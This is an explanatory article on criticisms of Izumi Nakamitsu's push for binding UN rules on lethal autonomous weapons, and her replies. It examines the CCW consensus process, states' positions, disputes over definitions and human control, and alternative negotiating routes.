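# Criticisms of Izumi Nakamitsu's approach to military AI, and her replies

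## What Nakamitsu advocates and what her office can do

Izumi Nakamitsu has been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since 2017. She holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General and heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In the debate over military AI, she mainly advocates rules on autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. UN documents call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems," or LAWS.

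Nakamitsu wants states to agree on binding limits on such weapons. She has pressed for this mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Military powers, campaigners and analysts have all criticised parts of that effort. How much of their criticism applies to her depends a good deal on her powers as High Representative, which are more limited than the title suggests.

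### The post and its limits

The United Nations Secretary-General's bulletin *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008) sets out the High Representative's role. She is accountable to the Secretary-General, advises him on disarmament, represents him when he requires it, and provides analysis for policymakers. She is also the main point of contact on arms control between the UN Secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) and member states. Her duties include "appropriate advocacy work" alongside other UN bodies, civil society, the media and academia. Speaking in favour of a treaty is therefore part of the job, although "appropriate" leaves open how far she may go.

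Her office helps states negotiate on disarmament, runs workshops and conferences, and provides the secretariat for treaty meetings, including those of the CCW. Three UNODA officials made up the secretariat at the annual meeting of CCW parties in November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). UNODA staff also circulate drafts on the chair's behalf and post delegations' statements.

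None of this lets the High Representative decide for the parties to the CCW. She has no vote there, cannot table a mandate for negotiations, and cannot compel a state to negotiate, sign or comply. In its advice on how to launch negotiations, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of about 270 civil society groups, likewise looked to states to agree a mandate by consensus or, failing that, to make a formal proposal of their own.

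Even Nakamitsu's power to convene meetings is limited. UNODA can organise a symposium, but the parties decide when the CCW meets, for how long and who chairs it. In September 2025 three regional groups of states told UNODA's staff that they had no candidate to chair that year's meeting. The following month one of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, put forward a Ugandan ambassador on the understanding that the parties would cut the meeting from three days to one and drop the general debate. Nakamitsu's staff could relay these messages but had no authority to appoint a chair or keep the meeting at three days.

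The 2008 rules do not forbid her to criticise a government, but the nature of her work probably restrains her. UNODA serves every CCW party, including Russia, the United States, China, Israel and Ukraine, and each has to trust the secretariat to handle documents and procedure fairly. Because the CCW works by consensus, a government that felt singled out could also hold up the decision she was asking for.

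Delegations are sensitive on this point. When the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons met in March 2026, Russia's delegate accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would make no accusations against states, and said the decision to confirm the rules would otherwise be void. The exchange is in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record. The condition applied to non-governmental organisations and not to UN officials, but an official who works with the same delegations has reason to be careful.

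### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention itself contains only general provisions. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the prohibitions and restrictions are in annexes called protocols. There are five so far, and the parties can negotiate more. Protocol I, for example, bans weapons that injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and Protocol V deals with explosives left behind after a war.

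Each party to the convention chooses which protocols to join. In March 2025 the convention had 128 parties, of which 121 had joined Protocol I and 99 had joined Protocol V, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise be legally binding only on the states that joined it. Because the parties adopt protocols by consensus, a single state can also stop the others from adopting one.

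Like the CCW, other UN disarmament negotiations have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules of the body, as Prizeman (2026) notes in a paper for UNODA. Much of the appeal of consensus in the CCW comes from the membership. Robert in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN member states in May 2025, pointed out that the parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. A rule that those states accepted would bind the armed forces best placed to build autonomous weapons, but consensus also lets each of those states veto it.

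### The expert group and its mandate

In den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. All CCW parties can take part. Other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and non-governmental organisations can attend as observers.

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE its first three-year mandate. They asked it to reach consensus on the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature." The mandate therefore covered only the building blocks of an agreement, which could be a binding protocol or a non-binding political declaration. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could both accept this wording because it left that choice open.

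The chair, In den Bosch, read the mandate strictly. He told member states in 2025 that a legally binding instrument "goes beyond our present mandate," and opened the March 2026 session by saying the group's task was "Nothing less, but also nothing more." The GGE was to conclude its work with a report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. CCW parties hold a review conference about every five years to examine the treaty and set its future work, and it was up to them to decide there whether negotiations should follow.

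Within those bounds the group worked on treaty-style language. With help from Australian, Brazilian, Philippine and Swiss delegates, In den Bosch drafted a "rolling text," so called because he revised it between sessions. It followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The 2025 version covered how to characterise the weapons, how international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to them, what to prohibit or restrict, and who is accountable. Possible restrictions included limits on the types of target, how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and how many times it may attack on its own.

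One disputed point was how much human involvement the rules should require. In den Bosch proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control." He asked member states whether an operator who only takes a device out of its box counts as having intervened. He thought probably not, but did not claim to know where the line should fall. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), he told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the GGE nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

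### Where the 2026 deadline came from

The call for a treaty by 2026 came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In July 2023 he issued *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper for UN members, in which he described machines that can take lives without human involvement as "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable." He recommended a legally binding treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which also wants a treaty, called the timeframe "bold."

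That October Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked world leaders in their *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* to launch negotiations on new rules and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026." They were more specific than the policy paper about what to ban. They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects no one can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning algorithms. For other autonomous weapons they wanted limits on targets, place, duration and scale of force, along with people able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. They accepted that humanitarian law already applies to all weapons, but argued that without a specific agreement states can hold different views about how it applies to autonomous weapons.

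The CCW parties agreed the GGE's mandate a month later. It provided only for a report to the Review Conference, and the parties wanted the group to finish earlier, preferably before the end of 2025. Guterres was asking for a finished treaty by 2026, but the mandate included no commitment to a binding instrument and no date for one.

Guterres repeated his deadline in a 2024 report, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed, and again at a UN meeting in New York in May 2025, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*. On 25 August 2026 he and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal, this time without an end date. "Negotiations must begin now," they wrote in the text that the ICRC published, and they called the November Review Conference "the clearest path available" for states to decide on them. UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapons controls*, from the UN's news service in Geneva,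 described the appeal as renewing a "deadline-driven push," although Guterres and Spoljaric were now asking for a prompt start. They also did not call for a blanket ban, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted.

### What Nakamitsu has said herself

Nakamitsu's video message to the GGE on 2 March 2026, which UNODA recorded in *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026), is a better guide to her own position than the two joint appeals, which she did not co-author. Her central principle was that "Human judgment and control must be retained in every use of force."

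Nakamitsu's sentence has no qualifier. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric had insisted on human control in "life and death decisions," and the rolling text used the qualifier "context-appropriate." Taken literally, her sentence would cover defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles as well as weapons aimed at people. GGE delegations disagreed about, among other things, whether to include existing defensive systems. But she did not explain what judgement and control should consist of, so her principle does not settle which systems are acceptable.

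She was more cautious about the law. She told the group that the Secretary-General had repeatedly called for a ban on LAWS that operate without human control, and for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. She gave her principle as the reason for his call. Her own view was that the elements under discussion "could form the basis for negotiations of such an instrument" within the CCW. She praised the group's progress on the rolling text, asked for "cooperation, flexibility and compromise," and urged delegations to make full use of the opportunity to counter the risks of unregulated development and use. According to the United Nations transcript, she did not criticise any state.

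Her message to the GGE's last session, on 31 August, was similar. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), she asks for consensus on the elements, warns that the "window for effective international action is narrowing," and speaks of "guardrails" where Guterres would speak of a treaty. She was more direct with the preparatory committee the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) records that she cited the joint appeal's case for starting negotiations on a binding instrument and urged states to seize the opportunity.

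Nakamitsu did not repeat the 2026 deadline in any of these three messages. That is weak evidence that she disagrees with Guterres, to whom she is accountable and who had himself stopped giving an end date by late August. But the deadline is his, and she should not get the credit or the blame for inventing it. The moral language is also his. When Mélanie Régimbal, who heads UNODA's Geneva branch, used the words "morally repugnant" at a press briefing in August 2026, she attributed them to the Secretary-General.

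Autonomous weapons are only part of military AI, and Nakamitsu has often called for new forms of international governance for emerging technologies in general. Guterres made more detailed proposals in his 2023 policy paper, where he asked states to develop norms for military AI through a multilateral process that also involves industry, academia and civil society, and to consider a new global body to reduce the risks. He also warned about the dangers where new technologies intersect with nuclear weapons. Nakamitsu did not discuss nuclear risk in her three messages, which is unsurprising in a forum for conventional arms. Her words about "every use of force" would logically extend to a nuclear launch, but she was speaking about autonomous weapons.

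### Whom the critics are addressing

Very little of the published criticism names Nakamitsu. Most of it concerns the CCW process she defends, the Secretary-General's deadline, or the conduct of states. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, and that objection applies whichever UN official proposes one.

Campaigners mostly criticise governments and the CCW. Shortly before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that civilians would be left "dangerously exposed" if states failed to act. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that reports on CCW meetings, blamed "some states" for using procedural arguments to prevent debate. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*,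 faulted the CCW after Russia objected to observers taking part in the meeting that produced the GGE's mandate. Stop Killer Robots has praised Guterres's reporting on the issue but criticised the CCW talks for their limited membership.

These complaints still apply to Nakamitsu's approach, but indirectly. She did not write the consensus rule or the GGE's mandate, and she cannot change either. But she has recommended the CCW to states, and a critic who thinks the CCW cannot produce results has reason to question that advice. In her 2026 messages to the CCW, she did not respond to any critic by name, so her side of the argument has to come from her general case for human control and for the convention.

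## Why major military powers resist binding rules

Russia, the United States and Turkey resist a treaty on autonomous weapons for different reasons. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, while the United States wants to clarify how existing law applies. Turkey will discuss the weapons within the CCW but does not want the discussion to lead to a treaty. All three addressed their arguments to the other CCW parties, not to Nakamitsu. But any of them can block a decision in the CCW, so her approach works only if they change their minds or accept a compromise.

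### Russia

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records Russia's delegate telling the conference's preparatory committee in September 2026 that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. The delegate said Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian benefits. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

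A serious argument against binding rules is that humanitarian law governs attacks with any weapon, so a commander who launches a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may already be breaking it. A ban adopted before anyone knows how well autonomous weapons perform could also rule out some that would harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do.

However, the delegate offered no evidence that autonomous weapons reduce harm. And if each state decides for itself what control means, two armies could use the same weapon under very different supervision and both call it lawful. Austria's delegate warned the same meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations."

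Russia held to this position in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions," even in a proposal that no longer promised a treaty. The talks were held in private, and Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a philanthropic group that has criticised the opponents of negotiations. But the account fits what Russia had said publicly two months earlier.

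Russia's delegate also used the phrase "far-fetched" at the September meeting to describe accusations that non-governmental organisations had made against states, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. The delegate was not claiming there that the humanitarian risks of autonomous weapons are invented.

### The United States

The US delegate sounded more accommodating, telling the preparatory committee that the GGE needed more time to work out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and when states should review a modified system. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their legal obligations. The statement did not rule out an instrument. It dealt only with weapons and did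 not object to international governance of AI in general.

The main US concern was legal accuracy. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate commented on a revised draft of the final report on 3 September, the day before the GGE finished, and wanted it to state legal principles correctly and clearly distinguish them from everything else. The delegate also pointed out that states belong to different treaties. The United States, for example, has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty containing many of the detailed rules on attacks. If a consensus text said that all states "must" do something only some had agreed to, lawyers could later cite it against the others.

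That is a reason to draft carefully, but it doesn't explain why clarification has to come before negotiations, since treaty negotiators also have to work out what existing law requires. Austria's delegate argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues left over from the GGE's final week.

Critics say the United States did more than correct legal language. Human Rights Watch named the United States and Russia among the states that weakened widely supported provisions of the report. In AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations."

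### Turkey

Turkey gave the plainest refusal. On the GGE's last day, its delegate restated Turkey's position that the group should not prepare the way for a legally binding instrument or draft one, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey still joined the consensus on the report and described the elements as a solid basis for future work, after putting a long list of understandings on the record.

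Several of these concerned the word "must." Turkey read "must" as describing only duties each state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. (India and Israel are not parties either.) Its delegate added that accepting the text did not mean accepting these duties as customary law, the unwritten rules that can bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Turkey also said that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

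These reservations make sense for a government that expects non-binding language to become law over time. They also make Turkey difficult to satisfy, because it objects to the treaty itself, whereas better drafting might address the US concern about accuracy.

### India and Israel

India's delegate told the preparatory committee that the agreed elements were "a strong and carefully balanced foundation," but India wanted the GGE to keep deliberating and suggested that states use it to compare how they apply the elements at home. It argued that the technology is changing quickly, that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, and that states "inhabit different security realities." The delegate did not claim that existing law is sufficient or reject a treaty outright. India's objections are mainly about timing and flexibility, so they are less absolute than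 Turkey's.

Israel's position is harder to determine. Lex International, which favours binding rules, judged Israel to be among the opponents but did not give Israel's reasons. That judgement is not enough evidence to attribute the Russian or American legal argument to Israel.

### Why China does not fit

China's delegate told the same committee that China "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention." Russia sees no need for new restrictions, so the two countries do not form a single bloc. But China did not call for treaty negotiations either. It asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step, which could mean more discussion.

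China's support for new rules also depends on which weapons they would cover. In a position paper to the GGE in 2018, it gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

- They carry a deadly payload.
- They operate without human intervention or control for the whole of a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn, and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

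A weapon that met all five of China's criteria would be of little use to most armies, and existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A ban limited to such weapons would not cover most of the autonomous weapons that armies want. China's short statement in September 2026 did not mention the criteria, so it does not show whether China would still insist on them.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

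States argue so much about definitions because two governments can both support a ban but mean different weapons, as China's list shows. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) named the definition and human control as key areas of disagreement after the GGE's September 2025 session. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a similar lack of agreement as the US military pushed to integrate AI into its weapons.

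The GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon, which it calls a "characterization," covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The difficult case is a weapon for which a person chooses the type of target and the machine chooses the individual object. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, counted such weapons as autonomous even if an operator set the parameters of the target.

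The parties drew a finer distinction in the final report, which the GGE's chair, In den Bosch, explained shortly before they adopted the text. A weapon that chooses for itself among the objects in a class is still covered. The parties treated a "specific group of targets" differently. This is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. The chair also said that a system is judged by what it can do. The GGE had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

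The word "lethal" caused a separate argument. Stop Killer Robots wanted to drop it because lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The December draft kept the word but made clear that a system used only to injure people or damage objects could still be covered. In the final report, the parties referred to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life."

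On its own, that phrase seems to exclude any attack that kills nobody. In den Bosch read it more broadly. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so a weapon that could kill is covered even when it destroys only an empty vehicle. On his reading, most armed drones would be covered, but a system that can only jam or disable equipment might not be. Future negotiators could also read the phrase differently.

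The differences are easier to see with a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an army loads one with the radar signatures of enemy air-defence systems and launches it over a large area. The munition detects three radars, picks one and attacks it without anyone confirming the choice. In a second mission, officers have already identified a particular radar battery, and the munition only chooses among the vehicles in it.

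| Definition | Munition chooses from a stored class of radars | Munition chooses within a battery that officers identified |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Covered, because setting the target type does not exclude it | Probably covered, for the same reason |
| September 2026 report, as In den Bosch read it | Covered, because the munition chooses within a class and can kill the crew | Probably not covered, because people chose the group |
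| China's 2018 criteria, all five required | Not covered if it attacks only radars or operators can call it off | Not covered, for the same reasons |

The second mission exposes a problem in the September text. If coverage depends on what the munition can do, it should be covered on both missions, because it is the same machine. If coverage depends on the officers' planning, the same weapon can be covered on one mission and not on the next. In den Bosch asked delegations to read the provisions together, but that does not resolve the conflict.

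Rules can also cover a weapon without banning it. Under the two-tier approach, an army might be allowed to use the munition in both missions, with limits on the area it searches or how long it flies.

The boundary of a weapon system is also unclear. Earlier drafts required its components to be "functionally integrated," but the final report refers to a combination "operating together." In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording excluded the station. Sari argues that under the new wording, sensors and computers could count as parts of a weapon system merely because they can contribute to an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, so they might have to review this equipment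 too.

In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one. If Sari is right, though, a binding duty could cover much of a military's surveillance network. That gives governments a practical reason to settle the definition before they accept new obligations.

### Whether human control is a new duty

Humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It does not expressly specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, and many supporters of a treaty want a rule that does. States that resist such a rule tend to see control as a way of complying with their existing duties.

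Suppose a loitering munition destroys a radar and kills only enemy soldiers, and the army took every precaution that existing law requires. The attack would probably be lawful if human control is only a means of complying with other rules, but if control is a separate duty, the attack could still be unlawful because nobody supervised the munition closely enough.

The September report is closer to the second view. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The US delegate also tied the two concepts to compliance. Turkey said the concepts "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant, direct human control. In its view, a weapon may act on its own within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

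The order of the words may also matter. In den Bosch had earlier proposed "human judgement and control," but the US and Turkish delegates described the final text as referring to "control and human judgment." In that order, "human" need not apply to "control." Human Rights Watch nonetheless took the report to affirm that human control is required, a question future negotiators would have to settle.

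### What the September report left open

The report was still a considerable achievement after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Any of the 128 CCW parties could have blocked it, and none did. They confirmed that humanitarian law applies to the weapons and agreed on restrictions on systems that cannot comply with it, measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability, and a characterisation of the weapons. But the characterisation is provisional. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization," and Turkey noted that it does not prejudice future understandings.

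According to Human Rights Watch, the parties also removed references in the final version to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law.

The removal of the predictability requirement is probably the most important of these cuts. The ICRC (2026) had argued in a working paper that this requirement, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot easily judge whether it will hit civilians. Some delegations replied that the terms were not agreed concepts in humanitarian law. In den Bosch tried to save the terms by adding explanations, but failed. The report still requires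 that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, which preserves part of the idea.

In den Bosch had already removed another paragraph himself on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria's delegate said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

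France listed further gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and how to apply accountability in practice. France and the United States both wanted more work on modified systems, but they differed on a treaty. France was open to negotiating an instrument, while the United States preferred to keep clarifying the law.

### Nakamitsu's answers

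In her 2026 messages to the CCW, Nakamitsu did not directly rebut the claim that existing law is enough. Her closest answer came in the message to the preparatory committee, where she said that advances in technology were "raising important questions regarding the application of international humanitarian law" and praised the CCW for strengthening that law's application to new weapons. Like Guterres and Spoljaric, she sees a problem with how states apply the law, and she was not arguing that autonomous weapons are beyond it.

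The states' own statements support Nakamitsu's view that existing law is unclear. Turkey needed a long list of understandings before it could accept the report, and the United States wanted more time to explain how the rules apply. If the law were clear, neither would have had so much to clarify. Russia's answer, that each state should choose its own form of human control, does not remove the uncertainty.

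Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) goes further than Nakamitsu, arguing in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that laws written to govern human decisions do not capture this kind of warfare. The article describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, and reports that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. These cases make the issue urgent, but they do not prove that the law has a gap. Soldiers are generally lawful targets, and whether existing law can deal with the civilian deaths depends on what the people who launched the weapons knew and whether a court could hold them responsible.

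Even if the law is unclear, states could clarify it without a treaty, through guidelines or by comparing national practice, as the United States and India suggest. The argument for a treaty is that governments can ignore guidelines more easily. Nakamitsu did not make that argument in her 2026 messages, although she passed on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty.

Nakamitsu has not directly answered the demand to settle definitions first either. But in March 2026, while the definition was still in dispute, she said that the elements under discussion could form the basis for negotiations. This implies that states can settle the details as they negotiate. Stop Killer Robots argued this openly, saying that the draft characterisation was good enough to proceed and that states should leave further work on a definition for the negotiations.

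The September report strengthens that reply. The US delegate praised the characterisation as "flexible and clear," so it is now hard to argue that the lack of any definition prevents talks from starting. Sari's questions about sensor networks and the uncertainty over "specific groups" still matter, but negotiators could discuss them during the talks.

Her position on human control is less likely to reassure the sceptics. Turkey's delegate insisted that the report does not require constant, direct control, while Nakamitsu has called for human judgement and control "in every use of force" without explaining how much would be enough. She has not said in these messages that a person can exercise control by setting limits in advance. If she accepts that, she and Turkey may disagree little on this point.

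## Why campaigners fault the consensus process

Any government can block a treaty in the CCW by objecting to it. Campaigners say this lets the states most invested in autonomous weapons decide how fast the talks move. Some governments that want stronger rules have made the same complaint. Reaching Critical Will reported that, at a GGE session in 2024, Panama's delegate objected to giving "preference to one very small group of states over the rest."

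Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) lists four faults in the CCW: the parties have no common purpose, they decide by consensus, they set no deadlines, and some try to keep civil society out of the discussion. It concludes that states should negotiate a treaty elsewhere. That advice was for governments, not Nakamitsu, but it conflicts with hers, since she has urged states to use the CCW.

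### The record from 2021 to 2025

The campaigners' main example is the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021. Most parties wanted a binding instrument, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for more than 100 states, called the need urgent. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed. In the end, the conference told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures." Switzerland and 15 other states responded that when governments invoke consensus to protect their positions, they should do so "responsibly and seldom."

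At the same conference, Ireland proposed informal consultations on the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons. The consultations would not have committed any state to a new rule, but Russia and Cuba blocked them, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Ireland complained that consensus had given "the power of veto to a small number of states."

Some later disputes were about whether meetings could take place at all. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, which it blamed on sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and three in closed, informal sessions. The annual meeting of CCW parties in November 2024 was also informal. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only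 if the meeting restricted observers.

The next annual meeting, in November 2025, lasted 31 minutes. Delegations adopted their report and set the dates of the 2026 meetings, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) described the short meeting as part of an effort to undermine the CCW.

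This is weaker evidence against consensus than the events of 2021. The parties had agreed to the shorter format to get a chair, and a majority vote would not have produced a volunteer. Varella argues that earlier procedural fights had made the job unattractive, which is plausible but difficult to prove. The shortage continued into 2026, when the Non-Aligned Movement could not find a president for the Review Conference. Western states nominated a Swiss ambassador in June, five months before the conference opened.

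### Russia's dispute over who may speak

The procedure also affects campaigners directly, because it determines whether they can speak. In July 2022 Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation that was commenting on the GGE's draft report. They argued that civil society could not comment on a text that states were negotiating. Many governments, including the United States, defended the organisation, and the chair let it continue.

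Russia has since attached a condition to the rules of procedure, which the parties confirm at the start of a meeting. At the preparatory committee in September 2026, as at the GGE in March, it accepted them only if non-governmental organisations made no accusations against states. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the rules give these organisations no automatic right to speak in plenary. The chair took note, and the committee confirmed the rules without objection.

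Russia's position has some support in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006). Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit written contributions, but they may address the plenary only on matters in which they have special competence, and only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. The rules do not forbid them to criticise a government. But if the meeting decides by consensus whether to approve, a government can stop an organisation that has criticised it from addressing the plenary.

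### What the counts of supporters measure

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September 2026. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, or 55 per cent of the 128 parties. If every party had voted, those 70 would have been enough for a simple majority, which requires 65, but not for a two-thirds majority, which requires 86. Under consensus, a single party could have blocked negotiations even if the other 127 supported them.

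Not all of the remaining 58 parties were opponents. A 2005 UN legal opinion, which Human Rights Watch cites, defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority," so a party with no opinion can stay silent. For the same reason, an increase from 70 supporters to 100 would not have changed the formal position if Russia still objected, although it would have made the objection more awkward.

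Support had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations," according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Two months later the group had 46 members, by Stop Killer Robots' count. It included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, so support extended beyond countries with little military interest in the technology.

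Campaigners also use larger figures, which measure other things:

| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 130 states | August 2026 | States that have expressed support for a binding instrument |
| 76 states, including 70 CCW parties | September 2026 | States that support moving to negotiations |
| 163 states | October 2026 | Votes for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
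| 98 states | November 2026 | Support for a binding instrument midway through the Review Conference |

The August figure of 130 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and the November figure of 98 comes from the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The August total had accumulated over years. The lower November figure more likely reflects positions that states took around the conference than a collapse in support within three months.

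The September figure of 70 counted CCW parties that backed a particular next step, while the November figure of 98 concerned the goal of a binding instrument. A state can want a treaty eventually without wanting to negotiate one now, so the increase does not mean that 28 more parties had agreed to start negotiations.

### Whether CCW parties could vote

The treaty allows negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), any party can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the others whether they want a conference to consider it. If a majority of at least 18 parties agrees, he must convene one and invite all states, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate.

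The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September were enough in number to call a conference. But some of them might have hesitated to call one over the objections of Russia and the United States, even if they would have supported negotiations that both countries had accepted.

It is less clear what the conference could do once it met. Article 8 requires it to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention." As Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out, the article does not contain the word "consensus," so the answer depends on how states adopted the convention in 1980. They did so without a vote because, as Rosert (2021) explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, they could not agree on how to vote. Rosert cites a 1995 opinion in which the UN's legal office advised that this failure to decide had not created a rule, and that the conference was free to choose another procedure.

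At the 2001 Review Conference, however, the president stated that the parties had "proceeded on the basis of consensus and no decisions have been taken by vote," according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001). The statement describes a practice and does not prohibit voting, but a government that wanted to keep its veto could cite it.

Rosert proposes that the parties keep consensus as a goal but allow a two-thirds vote when they cannot reach it. The parties would first have to choose how to decide on that change. Rosert notes that a majority of parties would be a quorum for this procedural decision. However, a quorum sets how many states must be present, not how many must agree. If the parties required consensus for the change itself, Russia could block it.

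Under Article 8, a majority can therefore open negotiations, but perhaps not finish them. Any protocol a conference adopted would enter into force once 20 states had accepted it.

### The General Assembly route

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, can vote on a resolution before the full Assembly does, as Prizeman's paper for UNODA explains. The votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided:

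- **2023:** 164 states voted for the first resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives 152 in the full Assembly.
- **2024:** The committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.
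- **2025:** The committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).
- **2026:** 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. India joined it in 2023, and the United States and Israel did so in 2025.

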